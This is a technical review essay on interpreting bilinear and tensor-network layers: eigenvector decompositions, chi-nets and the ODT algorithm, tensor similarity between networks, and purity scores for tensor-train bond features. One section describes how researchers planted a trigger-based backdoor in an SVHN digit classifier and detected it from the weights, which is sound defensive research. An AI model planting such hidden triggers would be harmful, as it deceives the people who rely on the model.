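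The result depends heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In one test, five autoencoders were trained on the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights were identical throughout, so low rank is partly a property of the output directions the autoencoder supplies. The same correlations for random output directions would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include them.

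In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues avoided autoencoders by using a one-layer model, where the output directions can be words. For "swim", the first eigenvectors mostly reflected grammar that applies to any verb. After subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs, they found more specific eigenvectors. One responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and a negative eigenvector responded to water in other settings, such as rain and baths. The top positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to" and to putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" also begins "swimsuit".

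### Why an eigenvector can contain several concepts

The "swim" example is polysemantic, and the method has at least three features that make this likely.

The first is the square, which lets opposite patterns activate the same eigenvector. One eigenvector for the digit 1 has a 1 with one slant in its positive region and a 1 with a different slant in its negative region. Both are evidence for the same class, so the classifier can label them correctly without separating them.

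Rare features can also share an eigenvector. Pearce and colleagues imagine a dataset in which each digit occupies only one quadrant of the image, and expect eigenvectors that contain patterns for all four. The algebra supports this. If only one of $x_1,\dots,x_4$ is ever nonzero, then

$$(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)^2=x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2$$

on all the data, so one mixed eigenvector gives the same outputs as four separate ones. Language has many features that seldom occur together, which makes this a more serious problem there than for centred digits.

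Orthogonality can prevent eigenvectors from matching individual features even when no feature is rare. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two overlapping strokes of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and let the output be $(s_1\cdot x)^2+(s_2\cdot x)^2$. The strokes aren't orthogonal, so the eigenvectors are instead their sum and difference, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Pearce and colleagues suggest relaxing orthogonality with sparse dictionary methods.

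### What a unique decomposition would single out

CP decompositions don't require orthogonal factors, and a bilinear layer already contains one. Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, describe each hidden unit as one term of it. If $p_{ka}$ is the weight of unit $a$ in output $k$, the tensor for a layer with $m$ units is

$$T_{kij}=\sum_{a=1}^{m}p_{ka}\,W_{ai}\,V_{aj}$$

Kruskal's condition can hold for this tensor. The workshop's digit classifier had 300 hidden units, 300 input dimensions and 10 outputs, so its k-ranks could add up to $300+300+10=610$, and the condition requires at least 602. If the condition holds, decomposing $T$ into 300 terms recovers the network's own hidden units, which is little help to someone who finds those units hard to interpret and wants an alternative.

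The tensor also contains information that has no effect on the network's output. For example, swapping $W_a$ and $V_a$ changes $T$ but not the output. Arefin and colleagues explain that both input indices receive the same vector, so only the part of $T$ that is symmetric in them affects the output.

Symmetrising turns each unit into two CP terms, one with $W_a$ before $V_a$ and one with the order reversed. Both have the same output weights, so two columns of the output factor matrix are proportional and its k-rank is 1. With $2m$ terms, the other two k-ranks are at most $2m$ each. The three k-ranks therefore sum to at most $4m+1$, one short of the $4m+2$ that Kruskal's condition requires. The decomposition is in fact not unique, because we can rewrite the two terms of any unit that multiplies two different directions. For example, we can rewrite the terms of $x_1x_2$ using its eigenvectors.

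Uniqueness therefore depends on what we count as one term. Arefin and colleagues compare tied units, which square a single direction, with untied units, which multiply two. For one output whose interaction matrix has $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative eigenvalues, they prove that the smallest possible numbers of units are

$$r_{\text{tied}}=n_++n_-,\qquad r_{\text{untied}}=\max(n_+,n_-)$$

A product is a difference of two squares, so it can replace one positive and one negative eigenvector but never two of the same sign. In experiments with eight inputs, the fits were essentially exact with the predicted number of units and failed with one fewer.

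The output $x_1x_2$ can be written with two squares or one product. The earlier formula gives a different pair of squares for every $s$, and only requiring orthogonality singles out the eigenvectors. The product is unique up to order and scale, because a polynomial has only one factorisation, so using the fewest products recovers the two localised inputs. The two main eigenvectors of the negation circuit also have eigenvalues of opposite sign, so one product could replace them, and its two directions would lie close to negation and sentiment.

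With more than one product, a single output is no longer enough:

$$x_1x_2+x_3x_4=(x_1+t\,x_3)\,x_2+x_3\,(x_4-t\,x_2)$$

for every $t$. A second output can remove this freedom. If it equals $x_1x_2+2x_3x_4$, the only combinations of the two outputs that reduce to a single product are multiples of $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, so these must be the two units. Analysing one output at a time, as the eigenvector method does, discards this information.

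Arefin and colleagues prove how many units are necessary but not that those units are unique, so whether the units of a large trained layer are unique in this sense remains open. Finding them may also be difficult. When they built cubic functions from three known products, 80% of random starts recovered an exact fit, but none of 60 starts did for functions of degree five.

Some properties of a decomposition stay the same even when the individual directions change. For example, every way of writing $x_1x_2$ as a product or as a combination of two squares uses the plane spanned by $x_1$ and $x_2$. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports a similar result for language-model activations, in which the recovered input subspace was stable although the individual factors differed.

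Training can also produce separate units when mixed ones could compute the same function. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) split the input into three blocks and trained networks on the sum of two interactions, one between the first and second blocks and one between the second and third. This sum could be rewritten, as above, using units that mix all three blocks. However, every active unit in the bilinear network contributed to only one interaction, while most units in a comparable ReLU network responded to all three blocks. Removing the bilinear units for one interaction eliminated nearly all of it and preserved more than 90% of the other. The hidden units were therefore disentangled, in the sense of computing separable functions, without any decomposition. The target consisted of products, and Nema and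 colleagues caution that the result may not extend to perceptual tasks.

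## A three-layer tensor network trained on house numbers

Pearce and colleagues could draw the eigenvectors of a single bilinear layer as images because only a linear map separated them from the pixels. In a stack of bilinear layers, an eigenvector of the last layer describes a combination of hidden values, which are each polynomials in the pixels. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues developed a method to decompose the whole stack at once in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025). They call the stacked architecture a chi-net, where "chi" stands for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable".

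### A network that unfolds into a tree

A chi-net starts with a linear embedding, which turns the image into a vector of hidden values. Several bilinear layers follow, and a final linear map produces the class scores. On their own, three bilinear layers could only compute terms that multiply exactly eight pixel values. Dooms and colleagues therefore append a constant 1 to the input. A layer can multiply a value by this constant to pass it on unchanged, so the network can also compute terms of every lower degree.

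Running the network takes only ordinary matrix operations. To analyse it, we can treat the two inputs of each bilinear layer as separate copies of the same vector. The third layer then receives two copies of the second layer's output, which depend on four copies of the first layer's output and eight copies of the image. This gives a tree of tensors that is linear in each copy of the image. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, writing the tree out as one array would take about $10^{25}$ numbers. But all copies of a layer have the same weights, so the algorithm needs to process each layer only once.

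### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

The basis of the internal indices that join the layers can be changed without changing the network's output, so the size of the weights in one layer means little by itself. For example, if the embedding computes $h_1=10x_1$ and $h_2=x_2$, and the next layer outputs $0.001h_1^2+h_2^2$, then the network computes $0.1x_1^2+x_2^2$. This depends mostly on $x_2$, even though the embedding's weight on $x_1$ is ten times larger. The algorithm, called ODT after its three steps, therefore ranks directions by their contribution to the output of the whole network.

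Orthogonalisation works upwards from the input. It flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix and factorises the matrix as $RQ$, where $Q$ has orthogonal rows of length 1. The layer keeps $Q$, and the next layer absorbs $R$ into both of its inputs. In the example, $Q$ is the identity and $R$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so the next layer's coefficients change from 0.001 and 1 to 0.1 and 1. The network's output stays the same, but differences in scale are no longer hidden in its lower layers.

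Diagonalisation works back down from the output. Let $u$ be the final linear map, and let $f^{(i)}_{ajm}$ be the weight of the product of inputs $j$ and $m$ in output $a$ of layer $i$. For a network with $L$ layers, the algorithm computes the Gram matrices

$$G^{(L+1)}=u^{\top}u,\qquad G^{(i)}_{jk}=\sum_{a,b,m}f^{(i)}_{ajm}\,G^{(i+1)}_{ab}\,f^{(i)}_{bkm}$$

Since $G^{(i+1)}$ accounts for everything above layer $i$, $G^{(i)}$ measures how strongly each input direction of layer $i$ affects the final output. Its eigenvectors are the new factors, and its eigenvalues are the squares of their singular values. In the example, the Gram matrix of the hidden values is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. The $x_2$ direction therefore comes first, with a singular value of 1, and the $x_1$ direction comes second, with 0.1.

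Truncation deletes the factors with the smallest singular values. The unfolded tree of a three-layer chi-net has 15 internal indices. If truncating each one discards at most $\varepsilon^2/15$ of the tensor's squared norm, the relative error of the whole tensor is at most $\varepsilon$. For an error of 10%, each truncation may discard about 0.07% of the squared norm. The norm doesn't weight realistic images more heavily than other inputs, so the bound doesn't directly limit the loss in accuracy.

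The algorithm's memory use grows with the cube of the number of hidden dimensions. One layer's tensor has about 17 million entries when there are 256 hidden dimensions, and about 69 billion when there are 4,096, a common width for language models.

### Accuracy and effective dimensions

Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer chi-net with 256 hidden dimensions on greyscale versions of images from SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers. The chi-net classified 85.4% of the test images correctly. A ReLU network of the same depth reached 87.3%, so the chi-net made about 15% more errors. A linear model reached 23%.

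After ODT, removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly. The table compares the effective dimensions from ODT with those from a separate SVD of each layer. The effective dimension accounts for the sizes of the singular values, so one dominant direction and many tiny ones give a number close to 1.

| Position in the network | SVD of each layer | ODT |
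|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After the first layer | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After the second layer | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After the third layer | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The difference is smaller than it looks. The third layer's output affects only ten class scores, so ODT can't find more than ten nonzero singular values there in any network. The very low values near the input occur because the appended constant dominates. Without the constant, the effective dimension was about 14 in every layer. That is still small compared with 256, and Dooms and colleagues believe it reflects the intrinsic dimensionality of the dataset.

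Products with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices in the first two layers. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these layers mostly add up values from the layer below. The constant also comes out as a separate, leading factor because, if every term multiplies it by one other direction, it has as much squared weight as all the other directions together.

The network therefore behaves much like a single bilinear layer on top of a linear embedding. Consistent with this, a one-layer chi-net reached 83.8% accuracy, only 1.6 percentage points less than the three-layer one. SVHN is thus a fairly easy test for a method meant for deep networks. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have more complex interactions across layers, which will be harder to interpret.

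### Sparse interactions are not localised factors

Some of the six most important embedding factors, drawn as images, are edge detectors that cover a small region. Others resemble whole digits, and Dooms and colleagues call these proto-digits. The interaction matrices are sparse in the first two layers and denser in the last.

In a sparse interaction matrix, few pairs of factors interact, but each factor may still cover many pixels. For example, the output $(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)^2$ can be written with single pixels as factors. Each factor then has a Hoyer density of 0, but all sixteen entries of the interaction matrix are nonzero. In an orthogonal basis whose first direction is $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, only one entry is nonzero, but that first direction has a density of 1. A proto-digit can therefore have very sparse interactions.

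ODT diagonalises a combination of all the interaction matrices in a layer, not each one separately, so it doesn't force them to be sparse. Their sparsity is therefore a property of this network, but much of it is another consequence of near-linearity, because the products with the constant occupy only one row and one column of each matrix.

Near-linearity also allowed Dooms and colleagues to draw the features of the last layer. They computed the eigenvectors for each digit and projected them to pixels through the linear parts of the lower layers. The first positive eigenvector often shows a typical example of the digit, and the second its most prominent stroke. As with MNIST, negative eigenvectors tend to show strokes that would turn the digit into another, such as one that closes the top of a 5 to make it look like a 9.

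A few features are not always enough to explain a prediction. For a photograph of a 3 that looked much like a 9, the largest positive contribution came from a feature for 9. The network still classified the image as a 3, because many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9. Someone who looked only at the features with the largest contributions would probably have predicted the wrong digit.

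### From low rank to meaning

Because of basis freedom, the truncation results are evidence for the subspace that ODT keeps, but not for the individual factors. ODT selects those factors by requiring them to be orthogonal and ordered by singular value. Factors with nearly equal singular values are especially unreliable because a small change in the weights can mix them.

The training procedure also affects how the factors look. Dooms and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images. Noise with variance $s^2$ in every pixel adds $s^2\lVert v\rVert^2$ to the variance of the overlap $v\cdot x$, which discourages weight on pixels that carry no useful information. Pearce and colleagues found that noise made the eigenvectors much cleaner in their MNIST experiments. Dooms and colleagues write that they used no other regularisation, but their list of settings includes a weight decay of 1.0, which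 can reduce the number of important directions. They don't report the same analysis without noise or weight decay, so it is unclear how much either contributed to the clean appearance or the low rank.

The six factors shown are those with the largest singular values. This is better than choosing the clearest pictures by hand, but with an effective dimension of about 14, six factors are probably less than half of those that matter. Dooms and colleagues give no density scores for the factors and did not ask people to rate them blind.

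The most useful missing control is an untrained chi-net, because products of random matrices also tend to have a few dominant singular values, especially as the number of matrices grows. A comparison with the principal components of the photographs would show how many smooth or digit-like patterns come from the data alone. Deleting the factors one at a time and measuring the accuracy for each digit could test whether they have separate functions.

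### Comparing whole networks from their weights

Because many sets of factors can describe the same network, it is useful to have a way of comparing networks that doesn't depend on the factors. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose tensor similarity for this purpose. For two networks with weight tensors $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\operatorname{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A|M|B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle A|M|A\rangle\,\langle B|M|B\rangle}}$$

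If $M$ were the identity, this would be the cosine similarity of the two tensors. Instead, $M$ has to remove differences that can't affect the output, such as the order of the two inputs to a bilinear layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer an $M$ that gives the same result as comparing the outputs on random Gaussian inputs:

$$\operatorname{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\mathbb E[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert A(x)\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\lVert B(x)\rVert^2}},\qquad x\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

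The similarity can be calculated from the weights without generating any inputs. It is 1 exactly when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. For $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 3, so the similarity is 1/3. An $M$ that only symmetrises the tensors would give 0 for the same pair, so the similarity of two different functions depends on $M$.

The method needs no data, but it does assume that the inputs are Gaussian. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested it on small networks that had to find the second-highest of four numbers. For eight of nine input distributions, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the actual outputs was above 0.9. In the ninth, one of the numbers was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61, probably because many of the weights then had no effect on the answer.

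Symmetrising the full tensor of a deep network takes too much computation, so the paper symmetrises each layer separately. This can give a low similarity score to two networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network computes $x_1x_2$ and squares it, while another computes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ and multiplies them. Both output $x_1^2x_2^2$, but the tensor for $x_1x_2$ is orthogonal to those for $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, so symmetrising layer by layer gives a similarity of 0. For deep networks, a score of 1 still shows that the functions are the same up to scale, but a low score doesn't prove that they differ.

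### Detecting a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tested tensor similarity on a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a network's answer when the input contains a trigger. They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on SVHN, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the upper-right corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%.

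They compared saved copies of the network from before and after it learned the backdoor. The scores below are the average similarity within each period minus the average similarity between the periods, so a higher score means a clearer change.

| What they compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, by cosine similarity | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
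| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity revealed a change that was barely noticeable in the outputs on clean images. Comparing the outputs on images with the diamond worked better, but required already knowing the trigger. The score for the 9 shows which class was affected but doesn't reveal the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than identifying the components responsible.

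### Equal functions can have different factors

The product $x_1x_2$ and its expansion into two squares have a tensor similarity of 1 because they are the same function. We can therefore use tensor similarity to confirm that a decomposition reproduces a network, even on untested inputs. But every exact decomposition scores 1, so we can't use the measure to decide whether to describe the network with one product or two squares.

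Restricting the form of the network can make the factors unique. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study networks whose hidden units raise a weighted sum of their inputs to a fixed power $r$. With $d_0$ inputs, $d_1$ hidden units and $d_2$ outputs, the function determines the units up to order and scale, for almost all weights, if

$$r\,\bigl(\min(d_0,d_1)-1\bigr)+\min(d_1,d_2)\ge 2d_1$$

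With 300 inputs and 300 squaring units, so that $r=2$, the left-hand side is 599 for one output and 600 for two. The right-hand side is 600, so the condition fails for one output but holds for two. A second output similarly removed the ambiguity in $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. But the theorem applies only to comparisons between networks of the same form. A network that multiplies pairs of directions may compute the same function with different units, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either form.

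Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* to choose the most concise explanation that is faithful to each component it explains, not only to the network's final output. For $x_1x_2$, this would presumably favour one product over two squares. They acknowledge that an explanation's complexity depends on the goals and abilities of the person interpreting it, so they minimise a measurable upper bound on that complexity. A shorter decomposition leads to a more concise human explanation only under a further condition, which they state explicitly.

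### Performance in language models

Most deployed language models are not tensor networks. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that their layers usually include a nonlinearity and that obtaining a bilinear version requires training from scratch. The second claim may be too pessimistic, because Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model.

Using bilinear layers in a language model seems to make training only slightly less efficient. Dooms and colleagues cite an estimate by Pearce and colleagues that it makes training about 6% less data-efficient. Training for longer can offset this when data are plentiful, but not necessarily when they are scarce. In experiments by Dooms and colleagues, ReLU networks benefited from more passes over the same data, whereas chi-nets sometimes did not. Abohwo and Mosen found that their approximately bilinear layer achieved a lower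 loss than SwiGLU in a four-layer model trained on children's stories.

Turning the whole model into a tensor network also requires changing attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in a text. Standard attention uses a softmax, which is not a polynomial, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace it with the product of two linear attention patterns. Their language model has only two attention layers and 2.9 million parameters, so it provides little evidence about performance, though it shows that they can compute tensor similarity for such models.

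The paper also cites an informal experiment with language models of about 500 million parameters. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. With attention replaced as well, the model needed about 4% more training batches to reach the same loss, although it also had about 10% more parameters. In smaller models the tensor versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings suited standard attention.

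These tests used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so it is still unknown how well tensor networks would perform at that scale. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that tensor networks would still be useful test beds for interpretability even if they perform worse.

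## Features inside a tensor-train layer compared with an ordinary layer

A tensor train can replace one weight matrix in a standard network and leave the rest, including the nonlinearities, unchanged. It also adds an internal index, whose activations, called bond features, researchers can inspect. Hamreras and colleagues tested whether these features respond to recognisable classes of image. They first posted their paper in May 2025, and the current version also reports the same measurements on an ordinary layer, a control that many of the earlier experiments lacked.

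### Thirty-two bond features

The network classifies MNIST digits. One of its layers takes 128 inputs and produces 16 outputs, and its weights form a chain of two tensors joined by an internal index with 32 values. The layer arranges its inputs as 16 groups of eight. Write $x_{gm}$ for input $m$ of group $g$, $o$ for the part of the output index that the first tensor carries, and $r$ for the internal index. The first tensor then computes

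$$h_{rom}=\sum_{g=1}^{16}A_{gor}\,x_{gm}$$

and the second tensor turns these values into the outputs. For a single image, each value of $r$ therefore has a whole table of activations, with one entry for every combination of $o$ and $m$. Hamreras and colleagues averaged over the table to get one number per bond feature, so each image gives 32 numbers.

The averaging discards more than it might seem to. Taking the mean over $o$ and $m$ in the formula gives

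$$\bar h_r=\sum_{g=1}^{16}\bar A_{gr}\,\bar x_g$$

where $\bar x_g$ is the average of the eight inputs in group $g$. All 32 numbers depend on the same 16 group averages, so at most 16 of them can be linearly independent. If one input in a group rises by 1 and another falls by 1, no averaged bond feature changes at all. The second tensor still receives the full table, so the network can use differences that the averages hide.

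The chain also doesn't restrict what the layer can compute, because its bond dimension of 32 is the largest that any 128 by 16 matrix can need when the indices are split this way. The two tensors hold 3,072 numbers, compared with 2,048 in the matrix they replace. The experiment therefore examines bond features in an uncompressed layer, and a smaller bond dimension might give different features.

### Purity in the better tail

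Hamreras and colleagues scored each bond feature by its class purity over 100 images, using the purer of its two tails (best-tail purity). Considering both tails makes sense because the sign of a bond feature is arbitrary.

The bond features had an average purity of 0.832, so on average about 83 of the 100 images in the better tail showed the same digit. An ordinary linear layer of the same width scored 0.926. The two networks were equally accurate over five random seeds, so classification accuracy doesn't explain the ordinary layer's higher purity.

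This is clear evidence that bond features are not automatically more selective than ordinary ones. It is weaker evidence that they are less selective, because an averaged bond feature can weight only the 16 groups, while each unit of the ordinary layer can weight all 128 inputs separately. A closer control would give the ordinary units the same group averages, or score the entries of the bond table before averaging them. Either could show how much of the gap comes from the averaging rather than the tensor train.

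Even 0.926 is little evidence of how a feature responds to most of the images. Suppose there are 10,000 images, 1,000 of each digit, and 83 of the 100 images that activate some feature most strongly are threes. A detector that fires on exactly those 100 images has few false alarms, only 17 among the 9,000 images of other digits, but it finds only 8.3% of the threes. Lowering the threshold would find more threes, but purity doesn't measure how many other digits would come with them.

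Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* compared several measures of how selective the network's units are. One measure, precision, was the share of the most common class among the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly. It gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. Even the most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. Gale and colleagues recommend measures that include both kinds of error, such as informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The imaginary detector of threes has an informedness of only about 0.08.

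An average purity also doesn't show how many digits the features cover. For example, a feature that just adds up an image's brightness needs no training, but it would have a high best-tail purity because the 100 images with the least ink are probably mostly 1s. A layer of 32 such features could have a high average purity while giving almost no information about the other nine digits.

### How many digits activate a feature

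Hamreras and colleagues' second test uses all the images instead of the extremes. For each feature, they compute the average activation for each of the ten digits and convert these ten averages to z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A feature selects a digit if the absolute value of that digit's z-score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A feature is active if it selects at least one digit, monosemantic if it selects exactly one, and polysemantic if it selects more.

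In the seed shown, none of the 32 bond features is monosemantic at a threshold of 1.0, about half of the active ones are at 1.5, and all of the active ones are at 2.0. Whether most features look monosemantic or polysemantic therefore depends on the threshold. The proportions are nearly the same in the ordinary layer, so this test gives no evidence that the tensor train makes features more monosemantic.

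The table uses a few invented features to show how the threshold changes the answer. It gives the number of digits each feature selects, using the standard deviation with ten in the denominator.

| Average activation | Largest z-scores | $\tau=1.0$ | $\tau=1.5$ | $\tau=2.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for one digit, 0 for the rest | 3.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for one digit, 0.5 for another, 0 for the rest | 2.66 and 1.09 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
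| 1 for two digits, 0 for the rest | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 for one digit, −1 for another, 0 for the rest | 2.24 and −2.24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second feature counts as monosemantic at a threshold of 1.5, even though it still responds half as strongly to another digit. The third never counts as monosemantic, but at 2.0 it is no longer considered active, so it drops out of the percentage. A feature that separates five digits from the other five has z-scores of 1 and −1, so it drops out at an even lower threshold. Raising the threshold therefore makes the remaining features look more monosemantic partly by excluding those that respond to groups of digits.

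By contrast, a feature that responds to only one digit, and equally little to the other nine, passes at all three thresholds. None of the 32 features was monosemantic at the 1.0 threshold, so none came close to this ideal.

### Why nearly every active feature passes at 2.0

The result at the highest threshold is largely a consequence of arithmetic. The following calculation isn't in the paper.

The ten z-scores of a feature add up to zero, and their squares add up to 10. Three z-scores larger than 2 in size would have squares adding up to more than 12, so a feature can select at most two digits. If both z-scores were above 2, the other eight would add up to less than −4, and their squares would add up to more than $16/8=2$. The total would then exceed $4+4+2=10$, which is impossible. The same argument rules out two z-scores below −2.

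An active feature can therefore fail to be monosemantic at 2.0 only if one digit is above 2 and another is below −2, as in the last row of the table. If the standard deviation uses nine in the denominator, the squares add up to 9 instead of 10, which makes it even harder for a second digit to pass the threshold.

We can also calculate the results for features with no real preference for any digit, by assuming that each feature's ten class averages are independent draws from one normal distribution. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25, such a feature would select about 6.5, 4.9, 3.5 and 2.3 digits on average. At 1.5, roughly half of the active features would be monosemantic. At 2.0, about 11 of 32 features would be active, and about 99% of those would be monosemantic. The published curve is close to these values.

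The curve is compatible with a layer that represents the digits well but whose individual features are no better than random directions through it. If the average activation vectors of the ten digits were all equally far apart, the digits would be easy to distinguish, yet the class averages along a random direction in that layer would have exactly the z-scores of the random model.

The seed shown also has only 32 features. If about 30 are active and half are monosemantic, the standard error of that proportion is about nine percentage points, even if we treat the features as independent, so a small difference between the two layers could easily go unnoticed.

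### The same layer with different scores

Basis freedom makes the scores of single bond features even harder to interpret. Suppose one bond feature has an activation of about 1 on every digit 3 and 0 on all other digits, and a second does the same for 8s. Both have a purity of 1 and are monosemantic at all three thresholds. If we rotate the internal index by 45 degrees and undo the rotation in the next tensor, the new features are, up to scale, the sum and the difference of the old ones.

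The largest activations of the sum come from a mixture of 3s and 8s, so its purity is about 0.5. The largest activations of the difference come from 3s and the smallest from 8s, so its purity stays at 1. The average purity falls from 1 to 0.75. At a threshold of 2.0, the sum is no longer active and the difference selects both digits, so the share of active features that are monosemantic falls from 100% to zero, although the network's outputs do not change.

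The opposite rotation would raise the scores just as much. A low score for bond features may therefore mean that the layer doesn't separate the digits, or that it separates them along directions other than the stored axes. Averaging over the other indices doesn't resolve this, because the 32 averages rotate in the same way as the full activations.

A useful control would apply many random rotations to the internal index and compute the same scores after each one. If the stored axes score no higher than the rotated ones, they aren't special, and a researcher should describe the space as a whole. If they score clearly higher, something in training has aligned them with the digits. This could happen even though the network can compute the same function with any choice of axes, because common optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size of each weight separately.

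Two older experiments with rotated axes gave opposite results. In one, reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared the MNIST test images that most strongly activated single units of a trained network with those that most strongly activated random combinations of units. In both cases, each set of images had recognisable strokes or loops in common. The researchers got the same result with photographs in AlexNet, and concluded that the meaning was in the space of activations more than in the individual units.

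In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with labelled concepts instead of inspecting them visually. They took the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and measured how well each unit's strongest activations overlapped with labelled regions such as objects, parts and textures. They then randomly rotated the layer's activations, and undid the rotation before the next layer so that the network's predictions did not change. After the rotation, the units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations produced smaller drops.

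The two studies used different tests, which may explain much of the disagreement. Someone looking at ten similar images can usually find something the images have in common, whereas Bau and colleagues required a match with a label that other people had already drawn. Bau and colleagues also counted different concepts instead of averaging a score, so units that detected the same thing would count only once. Counting bond features this way would avoid the problem of 32 features that all pick out 1s.

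The AlexNet result may not carry over to a tensor train, however, because AlexNet's units pass through a ReLU and bond features don't. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, reduced the number of interpretable units. They tentatively suggest that it helps the network rotate its axes while it learns. The axes of a tensor train's internal index are even freer to rotate, so there is little reason to expect them to line up with concepts by themselves.

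### Untrained networks

Another missing control is a network of the same shape with random weights. MNIST digits already differ as images, and a random projection preserves some of these differences. If an untrained tensor train had a purity of 0.7, for instance, the trained purity of 0.832 would be much less impressive than it seems when compared with a chance level slightly above 0.1. Freezing the tensor-train layer at random values and training everything else would help separate what this layer learns from what earlier layers provide.

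Work on sparse autoencoders suggests that using a random network as a control can change the conclusion. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders applied to language models with random parameters received scores surprisingly similar to those for a fully trained model. The scores measured how well automatically generated explanations matched the activation patterns of the latents. One possible explanation is that a random network preserves, or even amplifies, sparse structure in its input, so the latents can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned to compute.

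### More spaces to inspect

Hamreras and colleagues argue that tensorisation is valuable because it exposes more internal spaces, not because its features are more selective. In their stack representation, a tensor-train layer is a sequence of smaller linear maps, one for each tensor, with a set of activations after each map. An ordinary layer goes from its inputs to its outputs in one step. A chain of five tensors has four internal indices, so a researcher can look at four intermediate stages of the same calculation.

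An ordinary layer has no direct equivalent of these stages, but it is less clear whether they contain anything useful that a researcher couldn't see just as well elsewhere. All the maps in the stack are linear, so each bond activation is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. A linear classifier that predicts the digit from the bond activations could therefore predict it equally well from the inputs, with suitable weights. In this experiment, the full table of bond activations also has more entries than the 128 inputs, so the internal space isn't smaller.

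An ordinary layer can also be given the extra stages after training. A bond dimension of 32 is enough to represent any 128 by 16 matrix, so repeated SVDs would convert a trained layer of that size into tensor-train form with no error. If bond features from converted layers turned out to be as informative as those from layers trained as tensor trains, tensorisation would be useful for analysing networks, but there would be less reason to build it into them.

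The argument would be stronger for a chain with a small bond dimension. Such a layer has to pass everything it computes through a few internal values, so knowing what they encode would help explain how the network solves the task. Even then, what has to cross the internal index depends on which inputs are grouped together. The order of the units in an ordinary hidden layer is arbitrary, so a group of eight neighbouring units has no meaning unless training gives it one.

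The most direct evidence for the reply would be that inspecting an internal space lets someone predict or change the network's behaviour better than inspecting the inputs and outputs of an equally accurate ordinary layer. For example, a researcher might delete a subspace of the internal index and find that the network loses one ability but keeps the rest. A subspace is the right thing to delete because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes within it. Repeating the test with random subspaces of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to the chosen one. The purity and threshold experiments only measure how activations relate to digit labels, so they don't address this question.

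### Tensorised sparse autoencoders

Hamreras and colleagues also propose a tensorised sparse autoencoder that would use tensor trains instead of the usual weight matrices. There is no trained model to evaluate yet, though other researchers have trained and tested dictionaries with different tensor structures.

A tensor-train layer can need far fewer weights than an ordinary layer. An ordinary encoder that turns activations of length 4,096 into 65,536 latents has about 268 million weights. If we split the input index into $16\times16\times16$ and the latent index into $64\times32\times32$, a chain of three tensors with 64 values on each internal index needs about 2.2 million. The network could then have many more latents for the same memory.

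The saving comes from forcing the latents to share parts. At the extreme, with a bond dimension of one, each latent's direction is the outer product of three vectors of length 16. The first vector comes from a set of only 64, so 1,024 latents share each one. Larger bond dimensions relax this constraint. Sharing could help if related concepts have related directions, but it could also give unrelated concepts similar directions.

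The ReLU would fix the axes of the latents, but the internal (bond) indices would still have no fixed basis. Scores for the latents and the bond features would therefore need different controls, even though both come from the same encoder.

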